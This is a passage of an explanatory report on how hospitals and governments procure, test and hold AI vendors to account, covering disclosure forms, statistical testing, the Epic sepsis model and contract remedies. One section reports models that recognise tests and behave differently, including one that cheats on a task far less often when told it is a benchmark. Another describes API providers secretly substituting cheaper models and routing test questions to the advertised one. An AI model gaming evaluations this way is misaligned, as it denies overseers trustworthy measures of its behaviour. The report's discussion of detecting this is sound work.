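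The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces Technologies and announced a settlement in September 2024. Paxton's office alleged that the company's error-rate figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces denied misrepresenting its error rate and that the settlement carried no financial penalty. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports the company's objection that the industry has no common classification of errors in AI summaries.

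The objection is fair, but it shows why the figure was of little use to a buyer. Without a common definition, Pieces could decide for itself which errors were severe. If it counted an invented allergy as severe and a wrong discharge date as minor, a hospital that classified those errors differently would have calculated a different rate from the same summaries.

A hospital could not easily have checked the claim by reading summaries. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or roughly five years for one full-time clinician. A claim of one in 200 would take only about 600 summaries to check. A hospital should therefore be more suspicious of the lower claimed rate and ask how many summaries the vendor read to arrive at it.

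Nothing public appears to show that the hospitals asked this before they bought. Under the settlement, Pieces must either explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises or have an independent auditor substantiate it, a duty other vendors don't have.

### What hospitals can ask for now

Since the settlement, health care groups have given hospitals better questions to ask vendors. The Health AI Partnership, coordinated at Duke University, offers a free disclosure framework that covers a product's intended use, performance, regulatory compliance, data handling, integration with the hospital's systems, and support after launch. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework*, Mark Sendak, who helped develop the framework, wrote that model cards suit front-line clinicians who need a summary but lack the detail that purchasing decisions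 require.

The April 2026 guide from the Health Sector Coordinating Council warns hospitals that standard questionnaires and security certificates can miss bias and declining performance. Hospitals first rate each product on a four-level scale by the harm it could do, then ask more about the riskier ones. The guide puts AI-driven triage in the second-highest level, alongside tools that recommend doses.

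The guide also asks for more information than the FactSheet does about other companies' models. It calls for an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, outside services and other components in a product. The hospital can use the model's name to look up the developer's system card, but can't learn from the list what the model was trained on. The guide tells hospitals to ask about past model failures and recalls, and to check the vendor's claims with existing customers.

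The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies, publishes a model card template. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, compared the card to a nutrition label and said health systems were meant to use it when buying, according to *The organization rolling out AI ‘nutrition labels’ for healthcare* in Becker's Hospital Review. The template has fields for results on usefulness, fairness and safety, and for the type of test, the data and the validation process behind each result. A vendor that completed every field would disclose more about performance than any of the 39 vendors in the GovAI study did. But unlike food companies, which have to measure calories in comparable ways, vendors choose their own tests.

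#### Whether a vendor has to answer

No general rule requires vendors to complete any of these three documents before selling to a hospital, and the council's guide includes a disclaimer that its use is optional. A hospital can require bidders to complete one, as a city can with the FactSheet. US federal agencies, by contrast, must collect certain documents when they buy language models.

The closest thing to a disclosure mandate in health care is a 2024 federal rule on medical records software. It gave developers of certified records software until 31 December 2024 to provide "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply with it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists attributes that include intended uses, uses outside the tool's scope, and descriptions of training and test data. Certification is formally voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software,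 according to the National Law Review. The rule does not cover a chatbot that a hospital buys separately from another company.

The federal health IT office has since proposed to drop the requirement, as part of a plan to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The office may be right that few clinicians consult these descriptions while treating patients, but purchasing staff have a different use for them. The California Attorney General (2026), in a letter about the proposal, likened them to a nutrition label. A hospital that relies on the descriptions should require them in its contract, so that it still receives them if the federal requirement is dropped.

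#### Certification of the hospital

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance on responsible AI with CHAI in September 2025 and launched a certification programme in June 2026. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital system, was the first health system to earn the certificate, according to its announcement, *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026).

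The Joint Commission's certification programme is voluntary and does not validate individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Like ISO 42001 for vendors, it assesses how an organisation manages its AI. The programme may indirectly put some pressure on vendors, because hospitals that must show how they evaluate their tools have a reason to demand test results. But a vendor that lists certified hospitals among its customers has not provided evidence about its own product.

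### Trade secrets and long questionnaires

Vendors have reasons for writing so little. Several told Kuehnert and colleagues that public records laws could let competitors see their answers, and one described its methods as "our edge". The risk is real for a small company whose product is mainly a system prompt, some filters and a model its rivals can also use, because a competitor could copy much of its work in an afternoon if the prompt were published.

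The risk of copying justifies keeping the prompt off a public registry, but it doesn't justify much of what vendors refuse to disclose. Knowing that a chatbot gets 8% of answers wrong doesn't teach a competitor how to build one. Yet vendors in the study of seven cities also declined to break down accuracy by demographic group, or to say whether they would train their models on the city's data. Those refusals protect the vendor from embarrassment or an awkward negotiation more than from copying. Agencies could split the form, publishing intended uses, known errors and test results while keeping prompts and methods confidential as far as the law allows.

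Vendors that build on someone else's model also have a good reason to leave some answers blank, because they can't disclose training data that the developer won't show them. Some vendors suggested replacing those questions with a list of common models to choose from. That would save vendors work and give buyers the developer's name, which the present form does not require.

A stronger complaint is the burden of paperwork, which favours large companies that can pay staff to complete long forms. A company that sells to both governments and hospitals might face the FactSheet, Virginia's separate supplement for AI vendors, the American Medical Association's evaluation guide and the Health AI Partnership's framework. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample questions alone fill about 15 pages. Most of the vendors in the FactSheet interviews had 50 employees or fewer, so the person who answers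 the questions may also be the one who should be testing the product.

Buyers don't gain much from the duplication either, because they can't compare answers to different questions, and sometimes can't compare answers to the same one. On the FactSheets, one vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", while another reported precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%. A buyer might well choose the first, though its test may have been far easier. The second vendor was more candid in admitting that it missed its own target, and could lose the sale for it.

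A shorter common form would serve both sides better. Its questions about behaviour could cover which model and version the product uses, what the vendor has added to the model, which serious failures the vendor knows about, and how many errors the product made on a named public test, out of how many cases. Somebody would have to write and update a test for each main use, such as answering questions about city services or summarising medical records, but buyers could share the cost. A vendor would then run one test instead of writing many separate descriptions of its commitment to accuracy.

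The buyer also has to decide whether the answers will bind the vendor. Many contracts state that the signed document is the whole agreement, which can make it hard to rely on anything the vendor wrote earlier. The buyer can attach the completed form to the contract and have the vendor warrant that it is accurate. Vendors would probably then answer more vaguely and lose some of their trust in buyers, which led one vendor to give a city an imperfect but honest answer. Limiting the warranty to the test results and the model's name would avoid most of these problems, because a vendor can't be vague about either and could still discuss the product's weaknesses freely.

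## Testing whether the product behaves as promised

If a vendor warrants an error rate, the buyer can test the product against it. The test requires access to the product and far more questions than most buyers expect, and someone has to repeat it when the product changes.

### What each level of access shows

A hospital with an ordinary account can put questions to a chatbot and count the bad replies. This is enough to test most behavioural requirements, because they concern what the product tells users, whatever the cause. The hospital can run the same questions on two products before it buys, or on one product before and after an update. But it can't tell whether a bad reply came from the model, the system prompt or a filter, and it doesn't learn how the product answers questions its testers didn't think of. Some vendors' standard terms forbid automated testing, so the contract should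 expressly allow it.

Conversation logs contain the questions patients actually ask. If they also record the model version, the documents the product looked up and any text a filter blocked, an engineer can often trace a bad reply to its source. If the hospital also has the system prompt, it can see whether the vendor told the model to follow the rule that the reply broke. The model may not follow its prompt, so the hospital still has to read replies to check.

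Logs can be misleading too. A patient who gives up after a useless answer leaves a short, polite conversation that looks like a success. The vendor also usually keeps the logs, so a careful hospital will send a few dozen messages of its own and check that they are all recorded.

The deepest access is to the model's weights and the calculations it performs as it writes. Examiners with this access can confirm that the model is the one that passed last year's test, and can look for signs of things that don't appear in its output. Any buyer can examine an open-weight model this way, but developers of closed models rarely offer customers this access. Most hospitals lose little without it, because few employ anyone who could study a model's internal calculations. The weights also don't include the vendor's prompt, filters or documents, which are part of the product patients use.

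### How many tests are enough

A tester who sees no failures in n independent tests can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a product fails in a proportion p of conversations, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the tester can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

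To show that a chatbot fails less than once in 1,000 conversations, a hospital needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. For one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. If a single test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the hospital needs roughly 4,700 tests to support the claim of one in 1,000.

Small tests miss even fairly common faults. A chatbot that fails in 1% of conversations has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, and many buyers try far fewer questions than that in a demonstration.

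The tests also have to be independent. A tester might write 300 scenarios and use software to reword each one ten ways, producing 3,000 messages. But a chatbot that mishandles one wording will often mishandle the other nine. If results for the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5 (an illustrative figure), the messages are equivalent to only 3,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 545, independent tests. A perfect score would then rule out failure rates above about one in 180, rather than one in 1,000.

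#### When another model marks the replies

Reading 3,000 replies at two minutes each takes a clinician 100 hours, so testers often have a second AI model grade them. Even a grader that is right 99% of the time can be badly misleading when failures are rare.

If 10 of 10,000 replies break the rule, the true failure rate is 0.1%. A grader that errs 1% of the time in each direction will flag nearly all of the 10 bad replies and about 100 good ones. Those roughly 110 flags give a measured failure rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. A vendor that had promised to stay below 1% would appear to be in breach, although its true failure rate was a tenth of that limit.

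The tester could subtract the false alarms it expects, but the resulting estimate depends heavily on the grader's error rate. If the grader wrongly flags 0.8% of good replies instead of 1%, the same 110 flags imply a true failure rate of 0.3%. If it wrongly flags 1.1%, they imply almost no failures. Having a clinician read all 110 flagged replies is safer and takes less than four hours.

A grader from the same developer as the chatbot may pass bad replies because it has the same blind spots. Reading a sample of the replies it passed will turn up few bad ones if they are rare. Testers can have clinicians write 100 bad replies, mix them in with the chatbot's own and count how many the grader catches.

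### What hospitals learned from Epic's sepsis model

The best-known check of a vendor's accuracy claims in American hospitals tested Epic's model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, a conventional statistical model rather than an LLM, calculated each patient's risk and alerted staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone outside Epic had published a large test.

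In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a study of a sepsis prediction model, covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, according to a summary from the NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung institute. The model raised alerts for 18% of all stays, so only about one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

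In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise. The hospital and Epic had measured different things under the same name, and buyers and vendors could easily do the same with "medical advice" or "severe hallucination".

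Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The study used a standard measure, the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, where guessing would score 0.5. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old one at every site. Yet in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still running the old version.

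The four sites had very different results from the same product, even though each had tuned it on its own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a risk score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis.

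The 60% figure also leaves some patients out. Epic recommends ignoring scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the definition of sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. When they are included, the model gave advance warning in about 42% of cases. The exclusion is reasonable, since the model can't predict sepsis that has already developed, but a manager who saw only the 60% figure might expect too much of the model.

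Another study of the new version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that it scored 0.86 when the researchers judged each hospital stay as a whole, but 0.62 when they judged each prediction separately. By the second method, staff would get about 24 false alerts for every true one.

Contracts for chatbots also need to specify whether error rates are measured per reply or per conversation. If a chatbot gets 1% of its replies wrong and a typical conversation has ten replies, nearly 10% of conversations will contain an error. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 1% error rate even though a hospital's patients encountered errors in a much larger share of their conversations.

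### Why a passed test expires

A new model or an edited system prompt can make a test result out of date. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that hospitals validate a product again after updates, first in a copy that patients can't reach.

Patients' questions also change over time. A new drug or a bad flu season can fill the logs with questions that were rare when the hospital wrote its test. Testers also tend to write clear messages about one problem, whereas a real patient may mention chest pain halfway through a complaint about a bill. The hospital can keep the test closer to real use by replacing some test messages every few months with recent ones from the logs, after removing names and other identifying details.

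Short, frequent tests can catch sudden changes even though they can't measure rare failures. If a chatbot normally fails 0.5% of the time, a weekly run of 300 questions should produce one or two failures. A week with nine would be good reason to look for the cause.

#### A cheaper model under the same name

The company that runs a model may also replace it without telling anyone. Software that uses a hosted model sends a request with the model's name on it and gets back only text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might cheat. The provider could charge for Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model, but run the much smaller 70B version or a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely and needs less memory. It could make this hard to detect by mixing replies from both models, or by recognising test questions and sending only those to the advertised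 model.

Researchers have since developed better ways to check. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a service's replies with those from a trusted copy of the same model. The test is designed to use few questions and to avoid unusual ones that a dishonest provider could spot. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses providers that substitute another model for only some requests. It looks for individual replies that the claimed model would be unlikely to produce, after allowing for the different settings that honest providers use. When 10% of requests were substituted, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials with different substitute models.

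*API-TAIL* also raised false alarms on up to 6.9% of checks of honest services. At that rate, a buyer that checked an honest provider every month would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. After an alarm, the buyer should therefore ask the provider about it and run a second check before making an accusation.

Both methods need a copy of the claimed model to compare against, so they suit open-weight models. A hospital whose vendor uses a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't run them. Some processors can issue a signed record of the program they are running, which could solve this problem, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* points out that providers would have to adopt this hardware.

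For most hospitals, repeating the behavioural test is more useful than identifying the model. If a substitute follows the rules just as well, patients lose nothing, though the hospital may be overpaying. The test could still miss a small amount of substitution. If the real model fails 0.2% of the time and a substitute that handles a tenth of requests fails 2% of the time, the overall failure rate rises only to 0.38%. A 300-question test would produce about one failure with or without the substitute.

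#### Models that recognise a test

Some models can now detect when they are being tested, which makes a good result harder to trust. Oversight is also getting harder more generally. In its pre-release tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found signs that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

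A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it normally would. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its recent models, for cases in which the suspicion affected what the model did. Using tools that read the model's internal calculations, investigators found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts they audited, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that the company barely estimated how far, or in which direction, the behaviour changed. A hospital with an ordinary account could not have measured even how often awareness shaped the model's choices, because it could not read the model's internal calculations.

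A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In another forum post, peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tester gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat with a shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the tester added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used one artificial task, and the post describes the work as very tentative.

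If a medical chatbot can detect that it is being tested, this probably distorts the results on its obedience to rules more than those on its factual accuracy. Detecting a test can't give a model information it lacks about a drug interaction, but it might make the model follow an instruction to give no dosing advice more carefully. Testers can reduce the risk by using real patients' wording, spreading messages over the day and sending them through accounts that look like any other. They can also compare the failure rate in the test with the rate in a random sample of real conversations. If the rate is much higher in real conversations, the test is too easy, too recognisable or both.

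### How many hospitals test

A 2025 Health Affairs article by Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of American hospitals reported using predictive models. MedTech Dive reports that 61% of those hospitals said they had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had done the same for bias. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) explains that experts consider local testing essential because results on a generic dataset may not hold at a particular hospital.

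The next year's survey showed some improvement. The federal health IT office, ONC, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 71% had checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% had done so for bias. The figures differ widely between hospitals that belong to a larger system and those that don't.

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Checked all or most models for accuracy | Checked all or most models for bias |
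|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% |
| 100–399 beds | 75% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% |
| Non-profit | 72% | 55% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% |

A hospital's size makes less difference than whether it belongs to a system, probably because a system can test a model once for all its hospitals. The survey asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes even if nobody had tested the model on its own patients, and the sepsis results show how much sites can differ. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins were also more likely to test on local data.

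The answers are also self-reported, usually by the hospital's head of IT. The survey didn't define how thorough an evaluation had to be, so a check of 50 records and a study of 50,000 would count equally. In 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had checked its models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether it had checked them for bias.

Much less is known about how hospitals test chatbots and note-taking tools. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found from the 2025 survey that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. About a third had a chatbot for patients. The study gives no figures on testing, and the 2024 rates are a poor guide because generative tools are harder to test. A hospital can check a sepsis score against what later happened to the patient, but to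 check a chatbot's reply it must first decide what a good answer would have been.

Small rural hospitals may be the most exposed because they have fewer people to check the AI products they buy. After allowing for other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which have no more than about 25 beds, were 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI. They found no significant difference for generative AI. Critical access hospitals also tested less in 2024, when 59% had checked all or most of their predictive models for accuracy and 47% for bias.

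### Whether governments can do their own testing

The US government has given itself wide rights to test AI products, most recently in the General Services Administration's clause, but agencies may not have the staff to use those rights. In July 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that generative AI projects at 11 agencies had risen from 32 to 282 in a year. Officials named technical resources and budgets among their difficulties.

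In January 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track and resolve risks to patients from two general-purpose AI chat tools, which clinicians could use with patients' information. Without such a process, a doctor who notices a dangerous mistake in a summary may correct it and tell nobody, so the department misses evidence of how the tool performs in practice.

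Britain has similar shortages. In a National Audit Office survey published in 2024, 70% of the government bodies that responded described skills as a barrier to adopting AI.

Federal testing requirements vary by purpose. The Office of Management and Budget lets agencies use the vendor's documents to judge a model against the Unbiased AI Principles, without running their own tests. However, its April 2025 memorandum on the use of AI requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect people's benefits or medical care, before launch. An agency that can't see the underlying model must test it another way, such as by sending it questions and observing the replies. An agency can do this with an ordinary account if it has someone to write the questions.

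Agencies can get some help with testing. The General Services Administration's USAi platform, launched in August 2025, lets them try models from several developers in one place. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has expert testers, and in September 2025 it published a detailed comparison of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with American ones. Both mainly help agencies choose a model, so an agency deploying a benefits chatbot still needs to test it with its own prompt, documents and applicants.

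AISI has a similar focus. It tests leading systems before and after release, and the UK government describes its work as finding security risks and helping developers strengthen their safeguards. Checking whether a local council's housing chatbot gives correct advice is outside that remit, but the council can use some of AISI's tools. AISI has released its Inspect testing software for anyone to use, and in June 2026 it published a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. A hospital could use that test to check whether its chatbot meets a requirement never to pass as human.

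### What one serious test costs

A hospital's contract might prohibit a chatbot from telling patients to change a dose in more than one in 1,000 conversations. To check this, the hospital could run 3,000 tests using questions from messages that patients have sent about their medicines. An AI grader would flag replies that appear to give this advice, and two pharmacists would then read every flagged reply and 300 unflagged ones.

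| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists check the messages, test the grader and read replies | 105 | $15,750 |
| An engineer removes personal details, then builds and runs the test | 120 | $12,000 |
| A statistician plans the test and analyses the results | 20 | $3,000 |
| Managers handle privacy, legal questions and the vendor | 60 | $6,000 |
| Computing | | $1,000 |
| Total | 305 | $37,750 |

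Without the AI grader, the two pharmacists would spend 200 hours reading replies for each run, which would cost $30,000. Even with the grader, people's time is by far the largest expense, and the computing costs almost nothing.

Later runs are cheaper because the hospital already has the software. But the vendor can find the test messages in its logs after the first run, so the hospital should replace perhaps a third of them each time. At about $7,000 for each later run, the first year's total would be nearly $60,000 with quarterly testing and about $115,000 with monthly testing. These totals cover one requirement. Testing a second would cost less because the hospital could reuse the engineer's work, but it would still need new messages and more of the pharmacists' time.

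A large hospital system can easily afford to test a product that talks to hundreds of thousands of patients. For a 25-bed hospital, testing a chatbot may cost more than the chatbot itself. The Health Sector Coordinating Council accepts this in its guide, suggesting extensive validation for large organisations and a minimum set of questions for small and rural ones. But a small hospital's patients face the same risks, and the hospital can't measure a chatbot's failure rate by asking the vendor questions.

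### Ways to share the work

Shared laboratories would bring the largest savings. In late 2023, Nigam Shah, John Halamka and colleagues proposed in JAMA a national network of such laboratories for health AI. A laboratory could test each popular product every month. If 100 hospitals split the $115,000 cost, each would pay $1,150. Hospitals could also compare rival products on the same test, which vendors' own figures rarely allow.

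A laboratory can test only the version it is given, but hospitals change the prompt and connect their own documents. The sepsis model performed differently at four sites that had all bought the same product. Each hospital would still need a small test of its own, perhaps with 300 local messages, to check whether the laboratory's result holds there. The laboratory also has to be independent, because hospitals will have reason to doubt a good result if vendors pay for the laboratory or sit on its board.

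An outside auditor costs more per product but can see more. Vendors that refuse to show a customer their system prompt may show it to an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor can then examine the prompt and logs together. An audit is most useful when a test has found a fault and the buyer and vendor disagree about its cause. As with factory audits, the vendor should not choose or pay the auditor. The contract should also specify how many replies the auditor must read.

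Regional networks of hospitals are probably the most practical first step, because the sepsis study by Wong and colleagues has already shown how one could work. The researchers ran the same analysis separately at four health systems and combined the results, so no patient data left any site. A university hospital could write the test and the software, and smaller neighbours could run it on their own chatbots with a few days of staff time. The hospitals would learn how the product performs overall and where it does badly. Richwine and colleagues suggest that a federal programme for rural health could help small hospitals build the capacity for this kind of testing.

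Such a network depends on the goodwill of the hospital that does most of the work, which may lose interest once its own product runs well. Members could pay that hospital a fee, or they could each take responsibility for one requirement, such as emergencies, medicines or replies in Spanish.

AI tools can reduce the cost of all these arrangements. A model can play a worried patient through a ten-turn conversation, vary the spelling and language, and mark thousands of replies overnight. This makes it possible to test behaviour that appears only late in a conversation, which would take people far too long. But a simulated patient may not sound like a real one, which makes the test less realistic and easier for the chatbot to recognise, and the model may mark some replies wrongly. Clinicians should therefore supply some of the messages from real conversations and read enough of the replies to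 know how often the marking is wrong.

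## Penalties when a vendor breaks the terms

If a hospital finds too many bad replies in a test, its contract may offer remedies that range from requesting a correction by letter to ending the deal. Governments can also ban a vendor from bidding or sue it for false statements. The stronger remedies generally require more proof and place a greater burden on the buyer.

### Eight remedies

| Remedy | What the buyer must prove | What it costs the buyer |
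|---|---|---|
| Notice and correction | The product broke a term, with examples the vendor can reproduce | Staff time, and more bad replies until the vendor fixes the fault |
| Rollback | The new version fails a test that the old one passed | The new version's improvements and security fixes |
| Withheld payment | The product missed a standard on which payment depends | A dispute, and perhaps the service if the vendor suspends it |
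| Service credits | A measured rate missed the agreed threshold | The cost of measuring it |
| Indemnity | Somebody else has made a claim of a kind the vendor agreed to cover | Legal work, and any loss above the vendor's cap |
| Termination | The breach was serious and the vendor did not fix it in time | A replacement product, retraining and perhaps a lawsuit |
| Exclusion from future contracts | For a government, misconduct or poor performance that justifies a ban | One fewer bidder |
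| False-claims liability | The vendor knowingly made a false statement that mattered to payment | Years of litigation |

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, an article on clinical AI, recommends that hospitals secure the right to pause the product and, "where feasible", to return to a prior version. A pause is more dependable than a rollback because the hospital can switch a chatbot off without anyone's help. The contract should stop the fees during a pause, or the hospital will pay for a product it can't use.

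Service credits are easy to claim but usually small. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a chatbot and gets back 5% of the monthly fee whenever the chatbot fails a test. Each credit is worth about $833. Even repeating the dosing test from the previous section costs about $7,000, so the hospital would lose money every time it proved a breach. It can't demand an enormous credit, because American courts won't enforce a sum that punishes the vendor instead of estimating the buyer's loss. English courts reject a sum that is out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest. A better term would make the vendor pay for any test its product fails.

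Termination can lead to a long argument about how serious the breach was. In 2009 Indiana cancelled a $1.3 billion contract under which IBM was automating and running much of the state's welfare system. The first trial judge found no serious breach, but the state's Supreme Court later found one. The litigation lasted about ten years and left IBM owing roughly $78 million. Although the welfare system wasn't AI, a hospital that ended a contract over a chatbot's replies could face the same argument, and there would be even less precedent to settle it.

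False Claims Act liability is the penalty vendors fear most, but agencies can easily weaken it. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warns that a vendor could face a claim under the Act if it breaks terms that federal agencies label as material. But in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that such a label does not settle whether a term is material. If the government knows about a violation and keeps paying in full, that is very strong evidence that the term was not material. An agency that notices false replies and still pays the invoice therefore weakens its own case.

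### Caps, disclaimers and shared fault

In the TermScout sample that Mack analysed, 88% of AI vendors capped their liability, compared with 81% of online software vendors generally. The contracts differed more in what they promised. Only 17% of AI contracts committed the vendor to obey all applicable laws, compared with 36% of ordinary software contracts. A third of AI contracts offered to cover intellectual property claims, but that cover would not help a hospital if a patient took the wrong dose.

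Some liability caps are very low. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), an analysis of terms of service, quotes Anthropic terms that limit the company's total liability to the greater of what the customer paid and $100. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All six disclaimed warranties and allowed changes to the service without notice, and none gave any assurance of accuracy. The study excluded enterprise accounts, so its findings apply to a teacher or doctor who signs up alone, not to a hospital that negotiates its terms.

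A disclaimer weakens a behavioural requirement more than a liability cap does. If the vendor has promised nothing about accuracy, a wrong answer is not a breach, and the buyer has no remedy. A cap normally limits only the damages, so the buyer can still pause the product or end the contract. Disclaimers can also exclude entire uses. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of official guidance on AI in health care, describes Ontario's warning about vendors that disclaim use in "high-risk contexts", a term that covers most health care.

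Epstein Becker Green advises hospitals to seek liability caps that reflect clinical risk instead of ordinary software terms. One compromise is what the National Law Review calls a supercap, a multiple of the general cap that applies to specified kinds of harm. If the general cap is a year's fees of $200,000 and a patient wins $3 million, a fivefold supercap would raise the vendor's share to $1 million, and the hospital or its insurer would have to pay the other $2 million.

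The vendor may also blame the buyer. OpenAI's enterprise terms include an indemnity for outputs, but *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* reports that it excludes customers who "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant filtering or safety features. A hospital that loosened a filter because it blocked questions about prescriptions might lose its protection. The two sides can rerun the failed conversations with the vendor's default settings to find out whose change caused a fault. If the bad replies persist, the hospital's changes did not cause them. Nobody will be able to reconstruct the settings without a dated record of every change, so the contract should require both parties to keep one.

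### AI note-taking in the English health service

Hospital trusts and general practitioner (GP) practices in England's National Health Service (NHS) buy much of their own software, including AI note-taking tools known as scribes, so the NHS often does not buy as a single customer. NHS England, the national body that oversees the service, sets standards for products that other organisations choose and pay for.

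#### The warning of June 2025

In April 2025 NHS England encouraged doctors to use AI scribes. Pharmacy Business' *NHS warns doctors against use of unapproved AI software* reports that by 9 June it was warning them against unapproved ones. Alec Price-Forbes, the national chief clinical information officer, wrote that non-compliant products were "still being widely used in clinical practice". NHS England told trusts and practices to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with the suppliers of these products, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025).

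The letter placed liability for using a non-compliant product on the trust, the practice or the individual clinician. NHS England was not the suppliers' customer and had no fee to withhold from them, so it was in effect threatening NHS organisations and clinicians instead.

The standards dealt mostly with registration and risk assessment. SSLMCs, which represents GPs in Surrey and Sussex, told practices that any scribe that summarised consultations had to be at least a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk category. Each practice also needed a data protection assessment and a clinical safety case (a documented argument that the product is safe to use there) overseen by a trained safety officer. SSLMCs said it was unrealistic for every practice to appoint an officer, and that many of the regional NHS bodies that might help could not yet do so consistently.

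In November 2025, *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* counted 118 products marketed as health care scribes, some of them unavailable to British users. Vendors claimed Class I status for nine, but the researchers could confirm only six of those on the regulator's register.

#### A list of suppliers that certify themselves

NHS England responded with a registry. HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026) reported the first list in January, and NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers by October. Suppliers submit evidence about safety, data protection and how they monitor performance, so each trust doesn't have to request it separately. But NHS England makes only "preliminary completion checks" and endorses none of the suppliers, according to its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health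 and care settings*.

One supplier on the January list, Optum (EMIS), is missing from the October one. NHS England gives no reason alongside the list, and a company can leave for purely commercial reasons. A trust that uses the product can't tell from the registry whether the supplier's absence is a cause for concern.

The rules changed on 29 July 2026, when the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) announced that some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. The Royal College of Physicians noted in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that the registry had previously required Class I registration. A trust that dropped a scribe in 2025 for lacking registration might have paid to replace a product that no longer needs it.

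In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA advised hospital boards that contracts should include rights to monitor and address performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including when the model is updated. They did not suggest a maximum error rate or a penalty.

#### What is known about compliance

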